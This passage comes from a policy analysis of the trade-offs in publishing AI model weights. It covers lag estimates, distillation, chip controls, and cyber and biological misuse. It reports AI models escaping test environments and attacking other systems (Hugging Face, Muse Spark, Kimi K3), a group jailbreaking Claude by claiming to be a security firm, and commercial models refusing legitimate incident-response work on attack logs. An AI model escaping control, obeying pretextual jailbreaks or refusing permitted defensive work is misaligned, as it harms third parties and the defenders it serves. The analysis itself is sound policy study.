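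Even if authoritarian states ignore licences, that is not an argument against banning the publication of model weights, because it is the American developer who has to obey the ban. An American company barred from selling jet engines to China can comply whether or not the Chinese air force respects American law. Someone might steal an engine, but the company can guard its factory.

Opponents of a ban therefore still need the first premise of the disadvantage argument, that the state will get a comparable model anyway, while supporters need the premise that it would otherwise go without one for long enough to matter. As a rough calculation, if publication gives a state's army a comparable model *m* months earlier, and the licence prevents a share *c* of military uses, the army gains about *m* × (1 − *c*) months. When *m* is 6, the army gains six months if the state ignores the licence (*c*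 = 0) and three if the licence stops half the uses. When *m* is 0, the army gains nothing, whether or not it obeys the licence.

Evidence that a state ignores licences is evidence about *c*, but the case against a ban depends on *m* being small. People who argue that restrictions are pointless because China ignores the rules have usually assumed that *m* is small without arguing for it. Supporters of a ban can make the same mistake by assuming that *m* is large. ChatBIT shows that *c* was close to 0 for PLA-linked researchers, but not that they would have lacked a similar model without Llama. Chinese companies were already publishing models of that size by the end of 2023.

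Each side can cite the distillation campaigns in arguing about *m*. They show that Chinese laboratories can learn a good deal from a closed model without its weights, which makes *m* smaller. But the laboratories thought distillation was worth using thousands of fake accounts, so working without it would presumably have been slower or more expensive. Distillation also requires a model that outsiders can query. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public.

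Licence terms still affect companies that have lawyers and would risk harm by breaching them, and these are often in democracies. A developer who is convinced that authoritarian armies will ignore a military-use ban can drop it, as DeepSeek did with R1, so that it no longer burdens contractors who would comply. But the developer still has to decide whether to publish the weights at all.

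## Does withholding weights delay the states it is aimed at?

A limit on open models hurts a hostile state only until the state has a comparable model. The limit also delays other people, including those who defend hospitals and small companies, and they may wait longer than the state does. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this concern, using numbers chosen for illustration. Most estimates from government testers and independent researchers put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, which is a rough guide to how long the state would wait.

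### Three groups and four policies

Commey begins with a laboratory that has already trained a model useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or a rich criminal gang, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model. Opportunistic attackers have little money or skill, and more of them appear as access gets cheaper. The defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many of them short of staff.

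The laboratory can keep the model under controlled access, for example behind an API. It can publish the weights immediately, with default safeguards or hardly any. Or it can give selected defenders a head start of up to two years and then publish the weights with safeguards. Commey assumes that safeguards deter only casual attackers, because sophisticated adversaries will strip them out, and that they slow legitimate users slightly.

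Under controlled access, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate. The chance that it has one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−rate × *t*), and the average wait is 1 divided by the rate. The rate combines every route: theft, leaks, distillation, home-grown development and other companies' releases.

A constant rate of finding a substitute implies that a state that has searched for eleven months is no nearer to one than it was on the first day. That assumption is reasonable for a state waiting for an employee to leak a file, but poor for a state training its own model, which gets closer to completion every month.

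### A worked example

In Commey's baseline, the sophisticated adversary obtains a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and the defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, the adversary has a 61% chance of holding a substitute and the defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing the weights would raise both chances to 100% from the start, adding 39 percentage points to the adversary's one-year chance and 50 to the defenders'. It would add nearly 100 points for a petty attacker who had no other route.

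These figures are for a model that is equally useful to everyone. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to the adversary (1.10) than to the defenders (0.95). Multiplying usefulness by the points gained gives 0.43 for the adversary and 0.47 for the defenders after a year, so the defenders still gain more. At six months the adversary gains slightly more (0.68 against 0.67), and the two are equal at about seven months. The same rates could therefore lead to opposite advice for an official concerned with the next six months and one concerned with the next two years.

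Withholding weights can also start to delay the adversary more than the defenders if a government closes one of the adversary's routes to the capability. If the routes are independent, the adversary's total rate is the sum of their rates. Commey does not split the adversary's baseline rate of 0.95 a year, so the following split is invented: 0.20 for theft, 0.35 for distillation and 0.40 for foreign release. If closed developers stopped all distillation, the adversary's rate would fall to 0.60, below the defenders' 0.70, and its average wait would grow from about 13 months to 20. After a year, release would raise the adversary's chance of having the capability by 55 percentage points and the defenders' by 50, so withholding the weights would delay the adversary more.

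The routes are probably not independent. Chinese companies have built some of their open models partly with distilled data, so stopping distillation would also slow foreign releases, which the defenders use too. Suppose the foreign-release rate fell from 0.40 to 0.20 for both groups. The adversary would then have a rate of 0.40 and the defenders 0.50. The adversary would still wait longer than the defenders, but both would wait longer than before.

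### Which policy comes out best

Commey's full model weighs the benefits of wide use against the harm from a gap between attackers and defenders, casual misuse, and a one-time penalty for publishing weights that nobody can recall. At the baseline values, the defender-first policy scores highest, with a head start of 1.72 years. Safeguarded open weights come a close second, followed by controlled access and then nearly unrestricted weights. Commey warns against treating the 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

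A head start helps only if the chosen defenders put protections in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protections at rate *d* a year, the adversary finds substitutes at rate *s* a year and the head start lasts *T* years, the chance of success is *d*/(*d* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *s*)*T*)). With the baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95, a three-month head start succeeds 42% of the time, and even an unlimited one succeeds only 72% of the time. If the defenders are slow (0.5 a year) and the adversary is quick (4 a year), a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time.

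Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first policy in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges that Commey picked for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

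The same runs bear on the disadvantage argument, which is mostly about states. Controlled access wins 25% of runs in the slowest quarter of adversary speeds and 13% in the fastest. It wins 2.5% of runs in the lowest quarter of casual misuse and 38% in the highest. In this model, the case for withholding therefore depends more on casual misuse than on the Chinese army, and someone could accept the first premise of the disadvantage argument and still favour keeping a model closed.

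Commey also considers the extreme case, in which the state already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the weights then does not delay the state and deprives defenders of a tool, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough misuse by others or avoids a large enough irreversible loss.

### What the rates leave out

In Commey's model, how hard an adversary searches depends on the capability's value to it and the cost of searching, but not on how tightly the laboratory guards the weights or how hard others are searching. Landolt and colleagues (2026), whom Commey cites, instead use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move while anticipating that the others will choose their best reply. Their game also centres on giving defenders the model first. Commey adds the adversary's other routes, the share of defenders reached and the time they need to deploy, but leaves an adversary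 who responds to the policy for later work. That omission probably makes withholding look more effective than it is, since a spy service would presumably try harder to steal a model it could no longer download.

Assuming independent searches also leaves out events that supply everyone at once, such as a strong open release. This second omission matters more for the comparison between states and defenders. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, the Chinese army and an American hospital could download it on the same day. If foreign releases are the main source of substitutes, both groups get them at the same time, and the defenders' supposed disadvantage largely disappears.

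Anyone who obtains the weights still needs hardware to run them. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running K3, which a state can find far more easily than a small hospital can. Commey's baseline ignores the delay between obtaining a model and using it. In a variant that includes such delays, immediate safeguarded release beats the defender-first policy only if defenders start using the model sooner than sophisticated adversaries do. A ban on using Chinese models would slow defenders further, because they would obey it and a foreign army would not have to.

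### How far behind are open models?

Commey says that the rates are illustrative and that nobody has measured them. The closest thing to a measurement is the lag between a closed model and the first open model that performs as well. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the British government's estimate of this lag. ("Frontier" means the most capable models of the day.) In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, has published estimates in CAISI (2026), on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI collects its own findings in *Open-weight models*.

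| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | best open and closed models, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, several fields | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking tasks | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
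| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |

UK AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for earlier closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In longer exercises, where a model attacks a simulated company network on its own, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI trusts this comparison less because it has only a few such networks. Its internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

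CAISI uses a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. It then finds the American model with the closest ability score and counts the months since that model's release. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then one of the strongest American models, scored 1,260. Every 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

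Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index and compares when models reached the same score. Its two averages differ partly because they cover different periods, and the seven-month figure includes years when Chinese models were up to 14 months behind. They also cover different groups of models, since some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed, although in 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese.

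### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far V4 Pro lags depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI calculated a lag of only about two months from the results DeepSeek chose to publish, but eight months from CAISI's own tests, some of which are secret. DeepSeek's technical paper conceded a lag of roughly three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

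Public tests can mislead because developers may train on the questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because the people who run them often rent open models from outside hosts, whose faulty copies may score worse than the original. CAISI avoided the second problem by running the models on cloud servers it controlled, and checked the setup by reproducing some of the developers' published scores.

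An index that replaces its old tests can also give different results from one that keeps them. The engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks open models on a frozen version of one index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released only 64 days earlier. On a newer index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the same Kimi model scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Old tests become too easy for strong models, which hides the differences between them. For a government worried about dangerous abilities, the harder tests are probably the better guide.

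The lag also varies between abilities. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on general measures in July 2026, but it did much worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in Chrome's browser engine, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target machine, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

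K3 could still do harm. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, though no defenders were watching the network. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped. An open model that is half a year behind can still be good enough for a particular job, which in Commey's terms makes it a full substitute for that job.

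### Past lags and future delays

All these lags are measured backwards, from today's open model to the older closed model it has caught up with. Someone deciding whether to withhold a new model wants to know how long rivals will take to catch up with it, which can be measured only later.

The lag in months and the gap in scores can diverge when the best closed models improve suddenly. In May, Epoch AI estimated a four-month lag and an 8-point gap on its index. It also found that the best scores had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take almost seven months. Open models had therefore matched fairly recent closed models, but the newest closed models had moved unusually far ahead. UK AISI likewise cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the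 same schedule. Those jumps were some of the largest it had recorded.

Even so, the measured lags are short compared with Commey's baseline. An average wait of six months corresponds to a rate of 2 a year rather than the baseline's 0.95. At the higher rate, the adversary has a 39% chance of a substitute after three months, so release adds 61 points. After a year the chance is 86% and release adds only 14 points. The best possible success rate for a defender-first policy falls from 72% to 56%. If rivals catch up this fast, withholding weights gives a few useful months of delay and very little after the first year.

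### Chips or distillation

If the lag is mostly due to policy, governments can lengthen it, as Amodei argued in July. The two policies that might be responsible are chip controls and measures against distillation.

Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) together. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the United States' total computing power at roughly 16 times China's. It cites researchers who estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but it puts the measured lag at six and a half months. It attributes the difference to distillation and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation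 closes about half the gap, which it likens to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The numbers are consistent if each fourfold difference in computing power is worth about six and a half months, because a 16-fold difference would then be worth 13. But attributing exactly half to distillation is probably too simple. 80,000 Hours also describes other things that help Chinese companies, such as skilled researchers and DeepSeek's ability to get more out of fewer chips. These would shorten the lag too, and subtracting one number from the other does not separate their effects from distillation's. The 13 months is also an estimate for a situation nobody has observed.

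The Republican-led House committees that investigated Chinese models reached a similar view, but without giving a figure. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. "Much" could mean half, or rather less. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* sees some support for the distillation charge in K3's poor hacking results. A model trained on another model's outputs may learn only what that model is allowed to produce, and American companies block many hacking requests. But a laboratory might also do badly at hacking because it put its training effort elsewhere, so the results are weak evidence of distillation at most.

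Chips and distillation also overlap. By the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips, which Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there on rented Nvidia chips and fly home with it. A company that rents more chips can train on more distilled data, so the two contributions multiply each other, and it may not be possible to say how much each one added.

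Anthropic announced new defences against distillation in October 2026, and BIS restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies in November. Tom's Hardware reported that month that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind American ones, up from three to six, and that Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell whether the distillation defences, the chip restrictions or the fast progress of American laboratories that autumn caused it.

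Both measures lower the adversary's rate without requiring a ban on publishing. They also make withholding more effective, as in the invented example above, and so strengthen the case against publishing the best American weights.

### The delay nobody has measured

No study has measured how far a withheld American model slowed a state programme. Benchmarks can show when publicly released models reached a given capability, but not what the Chinese army uses. It may have better models that nobody outside has seen, including stolen weights, or it may be struggling to use models far weaker than K3. Commey's list of unmeasured quantities begins with the time sophisticated actors need to obtain an adequate substitute by any route.

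The most capable models in UK AISI's hacking tests have always been closed since the tests began in 2023, so there is no case from those years of a laboratory publishing a leading model's weights to compare with the usual practice of withholding them. For the strongest American models, the measured lag is still the best available stand-in for *m*, the number of months by which publication would speed up a state's army. That puts *m* at perhaps four to eight months today, and possibly more after the autumn's controls.

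For weaker models, *m* is close to zero. Tom's Hardware reports that Inkling 2 Mini, an open model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which had been available for several months. On that measure, the Chinese army could already download an equally capable model, so forbidding the American release would have delayed only people who preferred the American model.

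Whether a delay of four to eight months is long depends on what it is for. UK AISI values it because defenders can use the best closed models to repair software before attackers get open ones. Amodei values it because it would let democracies slow their own development without being overtaken. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead that would require, and none seemed to have a clear answer.

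Two models released in April 2026 allow a partial test of withholding. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale. CAISI found them fairly close on hacking puzzles, solving 66% and 71%, but Mythos Preview was much better at building working attacks. If Chinese open models match GPT-5.5 much sooner than they match Mythos Preview, restricted access would be a plausible reason. The comparison would be rough, because Mythos Preview may simply be harder to match. It would also measure the effect of restricting access to a model, not of withholding its weights, since both models' weights stayed private.

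## Who else gains when weights are public?

The disadvantage argument is about states, but anyone can download published weights, including ransomware gangs, would-be terrorists and the staff who protect a hospital's computers. Few of them could steal a model or train their own, so publication may change more for them than for the Chinese army. In 2026 both attackers and defenders used open models in computer security, and it is not clear which side gained more. There is much less evidence about biological weapons, where a mistake would do far more harm.

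### What an open model adds

A criminal who uses an open model might have found the same help from a closed chatbot or a web search. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond such alternatives. NTIA applied this test later that year.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists the framework's six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, then assesses how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then gives evidence of what open weights add, assesses how hard that addition would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, criminals already write scam emails by hand or with closed chatbots, and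 mail providers already filter them, partly by sender and links. An open model makes the text cheaper and more fluent, but the filters should still catch many of the emails, so the marginal risk is probably modest.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk of open models. The finding concerned research as of early 2024, when open models were far weaker, and did not show that the models were safe.

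How much risk a release appears to add depends on the baseline. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that an open coding model from Meta did no better on chemical and biological tests than similar open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. This is reasonable for a single release, but each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer accepts a model that raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task by one percentage point over the best open model. After ten such releases the chance is ten points higher, though every model passed the test. A regulator could instead compare each model with what people could do in a fixed year, say 2022, but would then blame new models for abilities that are already public. Comparing a model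 with existing open models is better for judging its release, while comparing it with a fixed year is better for deciding how much to spend on defence.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer who withholds a model by mistake can publish it later, but publishing it cannot be undone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional" for this reason. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which makes the open GLM models, so it does not come from opponents of open weights.

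Built-in safeguards do not last once weights are public. A closed model usually has two kinds of protection: training to refuse some requests, and filters and account checks on the developer's servers. Published weights include only the first, and fine-tuning can remove it. Tse and colleagues add that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it by accident, and that one person who removes the safeguards can pass the altered model to many others. If the developer later improves the safeguards, only users who choose to install the new version get them.

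Gomes objects that closed models share this weakness, because researchers have undone a closed model's safeguards through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. But the main advantage of a closed model is that its developer can notice misuse and end it.

Hardware requirements limit misuse to some extent. Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, since running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. These requirements offer less protection against misuse of smaller models, or of large ones that a careless hosting company rents out.

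### What attackers did with DeepSeek

The best-documented misuse of a model from an open-weight developer came to light on 29 October 2026, when the American security company CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China, had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group used ARTEX, a framework that lets a language model plan an intrusion and choose the commands. ARTEX has no model of its own, and the group ran it mostly on DeepSeek. A person picked the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

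Between 4% and 70% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the standard of proof. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), it also said that about 140 targets were compromised, but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

VAPOR PANDA gained mostly speed from ARTEX, an AI penetration-testing platform. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, said that a person hacking by hand types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike said one operator can probably now try more techniques on more targets at once, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). The group's techniques were familiar. It read mailboxes at a Greek government body using authentication keys from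 a 2022 file. The body had probably not changed the keys since then.

It is uncertain whether published weights made any difference, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models through an API. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says only that the group "may" have cut its costs by running models on its own machines. If the group used DeepSeek's API, the attacks would have been possible even if DeepSeek had never published its weights. Cost does seem important, since one intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost $280 at an assumed price of 20 cents per million and $7,000 at an assumed $5.

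Criminals also use ARTEX, the tool used by the state-linked group Vapor Panda. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Attackers had used it to take personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China probably carried out the South Korean attacks, and Google's threat analysts have seen extortion gangs using ARTEX since late August, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

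The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX systems, and that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most used because they were capable, fairly cheap and showed no guardrails when the user claimed to be doing a penetration test (an authorised break-in to find weaknesses). These attackers apparently did not need to remove any safeguards. Better default refusals would have made their work somewhat harder, though a skilled attacker could have got round the refusals.

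Attackers have also used closed models. Paul Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* (2025) reports Anthropic's announcement in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Claude by telling it that it was working for a security company. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of an operation against about 30 targets before Anthropic stopped it. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also run on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The marginal risk of open models therefore came more from giving these attackers a cheaper tool that nobody could switch off than from giving them a new ability.

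A weak attacker with an AI agent can still fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a man in Zhuhai who connected a DeepSeek model to an agent program. The agent found promising flaws by itself, but its three attempts to exploit them failed. Working by hand, the man took data from one system but never fully compromised a target.

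Attackers who use a cheap model to exploit old keys do not need the best model available. UK AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, but that gap did not protect the South Korean institutions. Forbidding the next frontier release would therefore do little to prevent such crimes, because the models the criminals use are already public.

### Tests of biological misuse

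There seems to be no public case of a terrorist group building a biological weapon with an open model, so the evidence comes from tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main kinds of test. In automated tests, the model answers set questions, such as 322 written by virologists about practical laboratory problems. These tests are easy to repeat but do not capture the back-and-forth of a real project. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift trials compare a group of people given the model with a group that lacks it, which comes closest to measuring marginal risk.

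*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on computer-based tasks for up to 13 hours. One group could use several language models and the other only the internet. The group with models did substantially better and beat experts' scores on several of the tests. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance. The trial involved no laboratory work, where a novice would meet problems that no text fully describes.

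The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American start-up Reflection AI, describes a smaller trial with a different result. The trial tested whether an early version of Reflection's Beam model gave novices more help than Moonshot's Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the sample was small and had a significant outlier, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reflection calls the trial one piece of evidence among several, and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

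These results are compatible because the trials used different tasks and models, and the larger one compared models with the internet while Reflection compared two models. They suggest that current models help novices with written work in biology, but how much they help in a laboratory is still unknown. For the same reason, a demonstration described by Tech Policy Press is limited evidence. The non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and got an answer. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that the answer would have worked or that a library could not have supplied it.

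### Hugging Face's defence

The strongest evidence that defenders gain from public weights is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models, which were looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark. They took about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Most failed, but the models got into several of Hugging Face's internal computer clusters.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the defenders wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events, work out what had happened, and separate real damage from decoys. The commercial models they tried first refused because the log was full of real attack commands, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the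 models that had refused much of the work.

People drew different lessons from this. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks as saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business depends on open models, said that defenders need such models so that they can work "without asking anyone's permission". In its own, more modest account, the company says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

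Closed models that refuse less would address Sacks's point, but there are two better arguments for open weights here. Hugging Face also mentions that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its own systems, which would not have been true with a closed model. A defender who relies on a hosted model might also lose access to it in the middle of an attack, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

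The test of marginal risk should apply to benefits too. GLM-5.2 was about a month old at the time, and Hugging Face did not report whether an older open model could have done the same job. If one could have, the case shows the value of having some open model, but not of publishing each new one quickly. Most defenders also lack Hugging Face's machines and staff. A commenter under the company's post asked whether smaller organisations could do the same, and another replied that four small desktop AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2.

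SANS's *SEC536*, a course on attacking AI systems, now recommends testing a capable open model before an incident. Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of open models in cyber defence, though it would not be hard to design. Researchers could give two groups of incident responders the same logs, let one use an open model and the other a closed model with vetted access, and compare their speed and mistakes.

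### Patches and vaccines

Amodei's contrast between software and biology holds up in one respect, because once a software flaw is found, most of the work of fixing it is done. A model that finds a hole in a browser can often suggest the repair, and the browser's maker can copy that repair to millions of machines for almost nothing. Getting people to install it takes longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* reports that developers issued patches when they disclosed a critical flaw in a popular web framework in December 2025, yet groups linked to China were exploiting it within 24 hours. Organisations that waited a week for their usual updates were exposed for six days, whatever AI model they had.

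Defending against a biological threat takes much longer than patching software. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, but large vaccination campaigns did not begin until that December, even with the fastest vaccine programme in history. After researchers find a dangerous change to a virus, companies must still develop a vaccine, test it on people and manufacture it, and health workers must give it to people one at a time.

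This changes how useful a lag between closed and open models is. If defenders get a strong closed model four to eight months before attackers get an open one, they can patch a browser many times over. Commey's model gives some support to releasing models to defenders first for this reason. But the lag is shorter than the eleven months that Covid vaccines took, and nobody could start on a vaccine without knowing which virus an attacker would choose. Defenders could instead stockpile masks, improve ventilation or make DNA suppliers screen orders, but these measures also take longer than a few months.

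A model can carry out an entire cyberattack, but a bioterrorist still needs equipment, materials and practical skill to grow a virus. Open weights therefore give hackers a larger share of what they need. Open models are likely to cause harm more often in cybersecurity, but any harm in biology would probably be much worse. A government could sensibly allow an open model that is good at hacking once defenders have had a head start, and still refuse one that gives a novice real help with a pandemic virus.

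Developers can also reduce the danger before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, says that changes to a model's initial training can improve risk management for open models. One obvious option is to leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data. A model without that knowledge can reveal less if someone removes its refusals, though it might also be less useful for vaccine research. Similarly, some Chinese laboratories have reportedly reduced their models' hacking abilities.

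### Whether many eyes make open models safer

Supporters of open models often borrow an argument from open-source software, that when more people read the code, someone should notice each bug. This is only partly true even for software. A serious flaw called Heartbleed was in OpenSSL, the open-source code that protected much of the web's traffic, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

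Weights are harder to inspect than code, but outsiders can still learn a lot from them. They can run a model without its developer's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and check the developer's claims. Tse and colleagues note that attacking a model with real attackers' tools is a more realistic test than probing it through an API, and that some research into how models work requires the weights. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but warn that publishing weights does not guarantee that anyone will examine them, and that answering questions such as where a bias came from also requires the training data.

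Fixing a flaw matters more than finding it, and open models are harder to fix than open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, they can submit a repair, the maintainers add it, and users update. An open model's developer can train a better version, but thousands of altered copies may go on using the old one, and people who want the flaw will keep it. A closed developer can quickly repair the model for every customer. Public inspection therefore helps people learn how dangerous an open model is, but does much less to make the copies in use safer.

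It is unclear whether openness makes shared flaws more or less common. Kapoor and colleagues expect customisation to produce more varied models, so that one mistake does not affect everyone. Tse and colleagues fear that a large share of applications may instead be built on a few open base models and inherit their weaknesses. The answer probably depends on the flaw. Fine-tuning a model for tax questions will change how it answers them, but a trick that makes it leak private data may still work.

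### Testing open and closed models alike

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that the government's voluntary review of new models should cover open models as well as closed ones. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, and MacCarthy argued that this should not excuse the successor from the same tests. Researchers have reported that Kimi K3, an open model, also escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's site.

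Testing the published version of an open model protects most companies that use the model, because they will run something close to that version, whatever criminals do with modified copies. The usual objection is that testing is pointless because the people to worry about will use a copy that the examiners never saw. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too. This is a weak answer, since a closed developer can at least see it happening. He would do better to separate deliberate misuse from harm that nobody intends, as in the Muse Spark case.

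For deliberate misuse, the examiners can test a modified copy themselves. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that worst-case assessment of an open model has to cover malicious fine-tuning. The examiners would remove the model's refusals, train it further on the dangerous task and measure what it can then do. If the modified copy still gives a novice no real help, it matters much less that someone will later strip the model's safeguards. Otherwise, the model's refusals on release day should not count as evidence that it is safe.

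Such a test can still miss things, because attackers will have years with the model rather than the weeks examiners get, and will be able to connect it to tools that do not exist yet. ARTEX made DeepSeek's models more dangerous without changing their weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes testing methods as immature and often opaque, so a pass would be weaker evidence than it sounds.

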